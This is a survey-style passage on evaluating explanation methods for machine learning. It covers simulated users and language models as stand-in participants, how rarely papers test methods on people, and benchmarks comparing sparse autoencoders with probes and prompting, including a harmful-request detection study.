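Madsen and colleagues call the use of simulated users unfortunate and say that it leads to over-optimistic results. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, had a modest use in mind for them, which was to choose the explanations worth testing on people. Their method, SimEvals, has three steps:

1. Generate many examples of the question that participants would face, each with the information they would see and the right answer.
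2. For each explanation method, train a separate machine learning model, called an agent, to answer the question from that information.
3. Compare the agents' accuracy on new examples.

An agent's accuracy shows whether the explanation contains information that helps answer the question, but not whether a person would notice it. Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three questions. They took the human results for the first from Hase and Bansal's study and recruited 80 online workers for each of the other two. "GAM" in the table is a model that users read as one graph per feature.

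| Question | Explanation | Agents correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model predict? | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Would raising one feature raise the output? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Did someone fill in missing ages with the average? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
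| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents' results identified the explanations that helped people most. They also showed that LIME was the best choice for the second question but a poor one for the third, a contrast that a single score would have hidden. Small differences were less reliable. On the second question, agents did slightly better with SHAP than without an explanation, while people did slightly worse. The difference for people was not statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues warn against relying on such small gaps.

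The agents were much more accurate than people, as Madsen and colleagues would expect. The comparison for the first question is also uneven, because the agents saw an explanation of the prediction they had to make, and Hase and Bansal had withheld such explanations from their participants.

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried the method on the second fraud-detection study. They trained agents on 1,000 transactions to detect fraud and tested them on 500 others. Neither the agents nor the professional analysts did significantly better with any explanation than with the model's score alone. This agreement is weak evidence for SimEvals, because two small studies will often both find no difference.

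The agents were less informative about single decisions. Their outputs predicted the analysts' decisions with scores of 0.68 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The fraud model's own score predicted them about as well, at 0.70 to 0.73. Martin and colleagues also used the agents to try out a new design that hid the transaction. The agents did almost as well as before with TreeInterpreter's explanation, but much worse with LIME's. A company could use this result to decide whether to test a shorter display on its analysts.

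### Language models as participants

A language model can read the same instructions as a person, so researchers don't need to train a new agent for each question. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to compare explanations at scale and presents the results as an approximation that could justify later studies with people.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) report the broadest check against human results. They adapted five published studies and gave them to 14 language models. For each model they calculated a rank correlation, which in four of the tasks is 1 if the model ranks the explanations as people did and −1 if it reverses the order.

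| Task | What they compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to watch a recommended film | 6 kinds of explanation | 0.76 |
| Learning a rule from explanations | 3 conditions | 0.71 |
| Using an AI system's advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Improving a model's training data | 3 conditions | 0.57 |
| Acting on advice after a loan refusal | 200 plans | 0.51 |

Averaged over the tasks, the models' correlations with the human order ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Every average was positive, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because with three conditions even a random order correlates positively half the time. Most models did better than that, but they may share errors, so their results can't be treated as 14 independent tests. The human order is also uncertain, because people's scores in the three conditions of the original teaching study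 were close (63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%), yet Kenny and colleagues treated the order as fixed.

The loan task instead measures the correlation between how small a change a plan requires and the language model's stated willingness to carry it out. People's willingness was only moderately related to how small the change was, so a language model with a correlation of 1 would be less like people than one with a moderate correlation.

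Kenny and colleagues also give a condition under which an inaccurate simulator still ranks explanations correctly. Let h be people's average score with an explanation, and let the language model's average be h + e, where e is its error. The order of explanations A and B is safe if

|e(A) − e(B)| < |h(A) − h(B)|.

Suppose people score 64% with explanation A and 59% with explanation B. A language model that is 20 points too high for A and 17 too high for B scores 84% and 76%, which is the right order. If it is 27 points too high for B, it scores 86% there, which puts B wrongly ahead of A. Over-optimism doesn't affect the ranking if it is about equal for every explanation, but it may often be unequal. For example, a language model will read a long explanation that a busy doctor would skip, so it could overrate long explanations. Kenny and colleagues expect rankings to be most reliable when explanations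 are very different in kind, but researchers most need help choosing between similar methods.

A simulator may also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted a text classifier's answers. The classifier was wrong about half of the texts, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. Yet language models that saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, probably because the same texts mislead both.

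Adding explanations changed the predictions little. One method described the classifier's dentist class with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both led to an average score of 71.2% on the group of occupations that included dentists.

*ConSim* tries to block this shortcut by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues tested this with a dummy explanation that only named the class, for instance by linking a label to the word "surgeon". The dummy outscored every real method that described the classifier's concepts, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a dummy in every test, using several simulators, choosing unfamiliar tasks and including more cases the classifier gets wrong.

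Their simulators were small models that did not reason step by step, so larger ones might make better use of explanations. But larger models are also better at solving the task without explanations. Kenny and colleagues found that their language models already classified short biographies so well that explanations could help little, and they left that test out of their main results.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) checks this more directly by giving people and language models the same counterfactual test. Both groups predict a "robot's" answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Comparing how much each group improves could show whether an explanation helps people as much as it helps the language models. Until such comparisons exist for a given task, it is reasonable to use a language model to shorten a list of candidates,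 but not to select the best one.

### Criteria that depend on the purpose

Neither the grid nor the three levels specify what an exercise should measure. Liao and colleagues argue that this depends on the usage context, meaning what the user wants to achieve. As a starting point, the table lists the properties with the highest average ratings in each context from their survey of experts and online workers. "Openness about limits" means that the explanation states when it holds and when it doesn't.

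| Usage context | Properties rated most important |
|---|---|
| Improving a model (experts only) | Faithfulness, stability |
| Assessing what a system can do | Comprehensibility, uncertainty, openness about limits |
| Making a decision with its help | Uncertainty, openness about limits |
| Adjusting how it behaves | Openness about limits, uncertainty |
| Learning about a subject | Stability, faithfulness |
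| Auditing a model | Faithfulness, openness about limits |

Compactness was rated lowest for decisions, at 3.09 out of 5, although researchers often use length as a proxy. Forward simulation doesn't test whether an explanation conveys the model's uncertainty, the property rated highest for decisions, because people can predict a model's output without knowing how certain it is. Liao and colleagues suggest asking participants to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain. A researcher without participants could calculate whether explanations signal more doubt when the model is less certain.

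They also propose using the ratings as weights. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.45 for comprehensibility, and method B scores 0.6 and 0.8. With the survey's weights for auditing (4.66 and 3.60), A has a weighted average of 0.70 and B has 0.69. With the weights for decisions (4.22 and 4.07), A has 0.68 and B has 0.70. The order changes only because these invented scores are so close. Most of the ratings lie between 3 and 5, so the weights differ too little between contexts to affect many choices.

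Kenny and colleagues organise evaluation by purpose too, and define a measure for each purpose that works for both people and language models. For advice to a rejected borrower, the measure is the average of F × B, where F is 1 if the person follows the advice and 0 otherwise, and B is the benefit of following it. Advice worth $500 that 20% of people follow scores $100, while advice worth $1,500 that 5% follow scores $75, although a measure of benefit alone would rank the second higher.

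Moshkovitz and colleagues think the deeper trouble is that researchers develop methods before deciding what the methods are for. They describe four linked challenges:

- Definitions: what the explanation is for, and who will use it.
- Properties: what it must satisfy for that purpose, such as faithfulness or completeness.
- Evaluations: how to test those properties and the explanation's usefulness.
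- Applications: what the user can do with it, such as correct the model or overrule it.

A failure in one area often comes from another. For example, a hospital can't choose between two tests of completeness until it knows whether doctors need to understand one decision or the whole model.

One objection is that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress in rising accuracy, while explanation research has no comparable signal. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

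Their main proposal is "task-grounded objective evaluation", in which researchers use a computed score only after showing that it predicts how well people do a particular task. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, they require researchers to validate a proxy before using it, but they tie the validation to a specific task.

They also offer authors a five-point checklist, shown here with answers for the pneumonia list.

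| Question for the paper | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Does it define its goal precisely? | Help doctors decide within two minutes whom to admit |
| Could an experiment refute its claim? | Yes, if doctors with the list decide no better than doctors with only the risk |
| Does it test faithfulness? | The list is the model, so it matches by construction |
| Does it describe a concrete use? | Admission decisions for pneumonia patients |
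| Does it test the method with people in that setting? | Compare the decisions of doctors with and without the list |

The fifth question takes the most resources to answer, and authors who can't run the study it requires may use a validated task-grounded score instead. For the pneumonia list, somebody would first have to validate the score in studies with doctors.

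## How many published papers reach each level

Three groups of researchers have counted how often papers about explanation methods include an evaluation with people, and they found 22%, 11% and 0.7%. The groups searched different collections of papers and identified these evaluations in different ways, which helps explain why the figures differ.

### The three counts

The highest figure comes from Nauta and colleagues, who searched the titles of papers at twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". The search returned 606 papers. After removing workshop papers, tutorials and work on other subjects, they found 312 that introduced a new explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a study with people. Some papers included both a quantitative evaluation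 and a study with people.

The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with a user study stayed at around 20%. Researchers seem to have replaced hand-picked examples with computed scores more than with experiments on people. Of the roughly 180 papers with quantitative results, 73 measured only one of the Co-12 properties, often coherence (plausibility).

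In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 records whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "explainable AI". Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation". Three people scored each of the 253 papers, and 16 were excluded as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested the method on people, which is 54% of those 237 and 0.7% of the original 18,254.

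Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences. The researchers give the period as 2023 to 2024, though their breakdown by conference also includes ICLR 2025. The model classified 11% of the papers as claiming to have run a user study and 56% as claiming to have tested faithfulness. The researchers asked only what each paper claimed, so the 56% includes weak tests of faithfulness as well as good ones.

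To check the model's accuracy, they answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with it on 22 of them, or 88%. With a sample this small, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The sample was also spread over 20 different questions, so probably only one or two of the answers concerned user studies. The reported share of papers with user studies, 11%, is small enough that errors could account for all of it. If no paper contained a user study but the model wrongly reported one in 12% of them, the figure would be about 12%. The error rate on this question is probably much lower, since a user study is easy to recognise. The share was between 9% and 11% at all six conferences, which is only weak evidence of accuracy because a consistent error would also produce similar figures.

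### How all three figures can be right

Suh and colleagues scored only the papers that matched their narrower search, and in effect counted the other 18,001 as having no human evaluation. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed studies mentioned only in the body of a paper. It also required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The search terms didn't include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 radiologists" would not have matched.

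If just 5% of the unread papers contained a human evaluation, there would be about 900 more of them, and the overall share would be 5.6%. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that the search missed many. It analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that contained user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection, noting that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. That supports their broader conclusion that most papers have no human evaluation, but not the "fewer than 1%" in their title.

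A more thorough search takes much more work. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* kept papers that never explicitly mentioned a user study if the results suggested that people had taken part. Screening the titles and abstracts of 8,226 records left 1,346 papers to read in full.

The 18,254 records probably also include many papers that nobody would expect to contain a user study, such as one that applies an existing method to crop data. Suh and colleagues accept that some work on scientific discovery doesn't need one, but think such cases are a small minority. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the records introduce a method, that 11% of those include a user study, and that no other records do. Then 3.7% of all the records would include a user study. If one in five of those used matching words in the abstract, the search would find only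 0.7% of all the records.

The gap between 11% and 22% is easier to explain, because the two reviews covered different kinds of papers. The older review covered the three conferences that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed and nine others, including conferences on computer vision, language and web search. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their procedure to the 2025 editions of CVPR and ACL, the leading conferences on vision and language, they got 19% and 20%. Their main sample also contains papers that analyse existing methods, and many about sparse autoencoders or mechanistic interpretability, whose authors often want to understand a network rather than help a particular user. The two figures therefore don't show that user studies became rarer after 2020.

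| Count | Share with a human evaluation | What the figure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 22% of 312 papers | About one new method in five arrived with some kind of user study at these conferences between 2014 and 2020 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 11% of 617 papers | User studies are uncommon at the main machine learning conferences, but the exact rate is uncertain |
| Suh and colleagues, all records | 0.7% of 18,254 records | Very few abstracts on explainable AI advertise an evaluation with people |
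| Suh and colleagues, scored papers | 54% of 237 papers | Even when an abstract mentions something like user feedback, nearly half the papers don't test the method on people |

The two conference counts leave out human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, according to Moshkovitz and colleagues. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) covers both that field and AI research, and analyses 97 papers with human evaluations, but still describes such evaluations as "rather sparse".

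These counts don't show how many papers should have included a user study. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule is that the evaluation should match the claim, so a paper that claims only to compute an existing explanation faster doesn't need one. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review of recent articles in which 97% stated that explanations serve users, but most did not test this with a user study. If these articles are typical, the counts are low mainly because papers don't test their claims about people, not because they make no such claims.

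### From "used people" to application-grounded

A paper counts as having a user study even if lay volunteers just chose the better of two highlighted photographs, so none of the figures above measures application-grounded evaluation. The best available estimate comes from Nauta and colleagues' review. Of the papers with a user study, 23% used domain experts, which the reviewers treated as application-grounded. Since 22% of the 312 papers had a user study, that is about 5% of all the papers.

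Their percentages also allow a rough breakdown by the highest level that each paper reached.

| Highest level | Share of papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdotal evidence only | 33% | 103 |
| Other evaluation without people, mostly computed scores | 45% | 140 |
| Study with lay people (human-grounded) | 17% | 53 |
| Study with domain experts (application-grounded) | 5% | 16 |

The last row has only about 16 papers, so a few borderline classifications could change the result noticeably. The reviewers also read only the main text of each paper, so they would have missed any study in an appendix.

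The share would be lower under a stricter standard. Experts can take part in artificial exercises, and Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that even the few existing studies of experts doing their own jobs have serious design flaws, such as the missing comparison in the anaesthesia study. Some of the 16 papers would probably not meet all four of Amarasinghe and colleagues' requirements.

Other considerations suggest that 5% understates how often methods get a realistic test. The review covers twelve conferences but no medical journals, where trials with doctors are more likely to appear. It also counts only papers that introduce a method, so it misses any tests that other researchers run later. For example, LIME appeared in 2016, and Jesus and colleagues tested it with fraud analysts five years later. The review wouldn't count their study, even though it evaluates a method that thousands of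 people use.

This 5% figure is different from another 5% in the literature, which is not about experts. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* cites a review of 381 papers, 5% of which focused explicitly on evaluating explanation methods. Nauta and colleagues cite what appears to be the same result, but describe it as the share of papers that evaluated their method and quantified its relevance.

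### The quality of the studies

Many of the evaluations that involve people are too small or too poorly described to show much. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 didn't report how many people took part and 3 gave only an approximate number. Many didn't disclose the participants' expertise or whether they had any connection to the authors, who might have recruited colleagues inclined to be generous. Many recruited college students to evaluate systems intended for doctors, pilots or security experts. Papers that did recruit experts sometimes had only two or three.

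The questions were also often so weak that a method could do well on them without helping anyone. In many of the papers, participants only had to say whether they found the output explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was obviously worse, for instance because it contained grammatical errors.

Small samples are common in fields where participants are expensive. According to *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, 14% of the papers included user studies, with a median of 8 participants. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) cites a review of medical studies that averaged 8.3 participants and had at most 21. Wagner and Schlippe found two larger studies, with 60 and 77 participants, though not all of the 60 were medical professionals.

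Suppose eight security analysts work with and without an explanation, and seven do better with it. If the explanation made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur about 7% of the time, so the result would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Testing each analyst on more cases would measure their improvement more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether other analysts would improve too.

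Larger studies can have the same design problems. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of their 607 papers with user studies didn't compare the explanations with a baseline or placebo, and tested them with participants and in settings unlike those in real use. Most also gave too little information for others to repeat the study. The number of user studies is therefore a poor measure of how much researchers know about the usefulness of explanations.

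### What practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who work with explanation methods, asking each about a recent project. The main results cover 34 researchers and practitioners, 24 of them in academia. The table shows how they evaluated the correctness of the explanations. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
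| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% | 13 |
| Used a clear quantitative metric | 35.3% | 12 |
| Didn't check, but expected them to be correct because they matched expectations | 14.7% | 5 |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% | 4 |
| Didn't check, and wasn't sure they were correct | 8.8% | 3 |

The 11.8% is close to the figure for conference papers, but this may be a coincidence. It represents only four people out of 34, so the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. The question was also about correctness, so someone who had run a user study of whether the explanations were useful might not have mentioned it. The researchers left out nine respondents who used only models that are interpretable by design. Three of those nine had run user studies, so including them would bring the total to 7 out of 43, or 16%.

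Although few had tested the explanations on users, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Such self-reports are reasonable evidence when people use explanations to debug their own models and can see whether the bug goes away. They are weaker evidence when the explanations are for somebody else, and half the respondents said their intended audience included experts from outside machine learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey.

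### Why studies with people are rare

Researchers most often attribute the shortage of user studies to time and money. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid these studies because they are slower and more expensive, though they describe this as anecdotal. Madsen and colleagues give a similar reason why application-grounded evaluation is rare in language processing research, and add that the results of each study apply only to one application. In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023), researchers who had run several such studies also called them time-consuming.

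Ethics approval adds to the delay. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the time and cost of getting it as one reason to prefer computed scores, and Moshkovitz and colleagues needed approval from a Harvard review board just for their questionnaire. A researcher with a conference deadline can compute a faithfulness score in an afternoon, but recruiting doctors and getting permission to study them may take months, during which a rival could publish a similar method.

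Access to experts may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of their time. The second fraud-detection study had seven conditions with 500 transactions each. At about 50 seconds per decision, roughly the speed in the first study, this comes to 49 hours, or about two working days for each of three analysts. Many research groups could pay for that, but far fewer could find a retailer willing to provide its fraud model, its customers' transactions and its analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with the same retailer and analysts as the first study, and had to keep the company's name secret.

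Some authors avoid the problem by having developers judge the explanations. *SoK* criticises this practice in computer security because a tool's developers have different expertise from the analysts who use it.

Other authors don't think they need a study with people. Among the 109 papers that Suh and colleagues scored as having no human evaluation, some authors argued that their method was explainable by design. Others had trained a system on data from people, or compared its explanations with human annotations, and treated this as enough. Some authors skip human evaluation even when they know about the problem. Eleven of the 253 papers in the narrower search cited a well-known 2017 critique by Miller and others, which found no tests with people in 23 workshop papers on explainable AI. Five of those eleven had no human evaluation.

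The rewards for running a study also seem small. In the practitioner survey, 18 of the 34 respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or had good documentation, and 16 because it was popular. Only 10 mentioned rigorous research and testing. Developers who want more people to use their method may therefore gain more from writing good documentation than from running a year-long trial with doctors.

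## Practical-task benchmarks for mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often test their methods on practical tasks that need no human participants, such as spotting harmful requests. Many of these tests evaluate sparse autoencoders, the kind of network used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude.

### What a sparse autoencoder produces

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers holds a list of numbers, x. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many of these studies use, the list has 2,304 numbers. A sparse autoencoder turns x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every number is zero, and then uses z to rebuild an approximation of x. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 entries in z, of which roughly 80 to 320 were active at a time.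 Researchers call each entry a latent. It has a direction d, which is the pattern it adds to the rebuilt list:

rebuilt x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant pattern. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the rebuilt x, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active latents low. A person, or more often another language model, then labels each latent after reading texts that activate it.

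Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAEBench* why it isn't enough to score an autoencoder on how accurately it rebuilds x and how few latents it needs. An autoencoder of unlimited size could rebuild x perfectly with one active latent, in effect by keeping a separate latent for every state of the model, but this would explain nothing. Pressure to use few latents can also distort them. If one latent represents words that begin with S and another represents "snake", the autoencoder can use one fewer latent by turning off the first whenever the second is active. The label "begins with S" is then wrong for an unpredictable set of words, a problem known as feature absorption.

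Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct data accurately also recover the directions it is made from, using artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance in the data. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%.

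Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real language model, so researchers turned to downstream tasks, where they can check the answers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argued in a 2025 report that if sparse autoencoders are eventually going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already enable something that is hard to do without them.

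A task can score an autoencoder in three ways:

- Detection: use the activity of a few latents to classify texts.
- Steering: turn up a latent while the model writes, and check whether the text contains the concept on its label.
- Editing: replace or switch off some latents, and check that only the intended behaviour changes.

The usual alternative for detection is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a text from the model's internal activity. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, so it doesn't need an autoencoder.

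### SAEBench and RAVEL

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures.

| Measure | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace x with the rebuilt x and see how much the model's predictions suffer |
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a latent, then uses the description to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts by profession, language or topic with one to five latents |
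| Feature absorption | Check how often the latents for a first letter fail on words that begin with it |
| RAVEL | Change one fact about a city or person and leave the others alone |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and keep other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Remove a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Switch off the latents for one class and check that only the probe for that class gets worse |

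To test spurious correlation removal, the researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learns gender as well as profession. They switch off a small number of latents associated with gender, typically 20, and test the classifier on people of both genders in both jobs. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the improvement needed to match a classifier trained on balanced data. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and the classifier trained on balanced data gets 95%, the score is 15/35 = 0.43.

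Huang and colleagues introduced RAVEL as a separate benchmark in 2024. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, a program learns which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 0.71 for an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models.

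The design that reconstructed x best did not come first on most of the other tests. With fewer than 100 active latents, the ranking on loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time, ranked fifth of seven on this reconstruction measure but first on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the last two measures in the table, at least in the usual range of sparsity.

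SAEBench mainly compares autoencoders with each other. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the tasks, so a high rank doesn't show that an autoencoder is worth using.

### AxBench and MIB

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders directly with simpler methods. It used the labels of 500 latents from each of four Gemma Scope autoencoders as concepts, and a language model wrote texts with and without each concept. Every supervised method learned from 144 examples per concept.

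In the detection task, methods had to identify which new texts contained the concept. In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it to include the concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1. The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so an answer that repeatedly mentions the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

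The table gives averages over two models and two layers in each. For detection, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method (retrains part of the system) | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means (average x with the concept minus average x without) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
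| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Autoencoders did worse than prompting at both detection and steering, and much worse at steering. The labels were part of the problem, since choosing the latent with training examples raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, although it didn't improve steering. The linear probe did very well at detection and very badly at steering, so the same methods can rank differently even on two practical tasks.

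The program in the last row only counted words, without looking inside the model, yet it scored about as high as the better autoencoder result. Wu and colleagues attribute this to regularities in text written by language models. A detection score above 0.9 on this benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a method has access to the model's internal concepts.

MIB (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has two parts. One compares methods for finding the circuit that performs a task such as arithmetic, and scores them by how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The other compares methods for finding where the model stores an intermediate result, and tests them by swapping that result and checking the output. In the second part, a supervised method that learns its own directions did best, and autoencoder latents did no better than the model's neurons.

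### Probing on 113 datasets

A fair objection to AxBench is that sparse autoencoders might be most useful when good training data is hard to get. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for such cases in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained probes on either Gemma-2-9B's raw activations or the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents that differed most between the two classes.

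To mimic a practical choice, the study compared two hypothetical researchers, one with five ordinary methods and another who also had autoencoder probes. For each task, both picked the method that did best on validation data and were scored on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. An extra method can lower test performance when it looks best on the validation data by luck.

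The researchers then made the tasks harder:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
- They changed the kind of text between training and testing, on eight datasets.

Autoencoder probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. In the last one, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99) but scored only 0.64 on French translations because it never activated on the French phrase, which its label would not have indicated.

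Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier Anthropic result in which autoencoder probes slightly beat ordinary ones. Their own autoencoder probes, which used only the last word of each text, beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, as Anthropic's had, but the baseline still used only the last word. Against a better baseline that could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) describe a pattern in which promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

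Probing is only one use of an autoencoder, and the researchers themselves call probing a proxy. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not help much with a task that a weighted sum already does well.

### Detecting harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, which matters to any company with a chatbot. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts also used different jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards) and different kinds of harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous-looking text.

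The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, better than probes that used a few latents. The opposite result was expected, because a linear probe can draw on thousands of numbers and so has more chances to learn accidental patterns. The best single latent was worse than the linear probe even on the training data. About 20 latents were enough to fit the familiar prompts, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

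A linear probe scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of x instead of x, and 0.039 lower after the extra training. The autoencoder was therefore discarding some information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether it had failed to learn the right concepts or whether harmful intent is too vague to be a combination of a few concepts.

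The linear probe scored so high that an autoencoder could at best have tied with it. The linear probe had also benefited from the autoencoder. From the autoencoder's latents, the researchers discovered that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, which they thought they might otherwise have missed, and they removed this clue before training any of the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to find a similar flaw in a dataset where text written by AI usually ended in a full stop, but then showed that an ordinary probe could expose it too.

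The team deprioritised basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing its own results and similar ones from other groups. It kept the autoencoders as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### What changed in 2026

Some of the 2026 work is more favourable to autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that poor labels had lowered autoencoders' scores in AxBench. They labelled latents by matching their activity to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a steering strength for each latent. Steering with these latents came close to the average score of 0.615 that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but stayed below prompting.

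This is an improvement, but the comparison favours the autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags in each set of posts, after removing latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts from existing labels. The result shows that autoencoders contain some latents that steer well, but this is less useful to someone who needs a particular concept, which may not be among them. Jørgensen and Hansen also consider the comparison with prompting unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a good reason not to count the worse performance against the autoencoder, but a company that wants to control its model would still choose prompting.

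The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the negative results mostly come from tasks where researchers already know the concept they want, and that autoencoders are much better at revealing concepts nobody thought to look for. This fits the discovery about questions in the harmful-request data, and nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. But the experiment with AI-written text shows that claims about discovery need strong baselines too.

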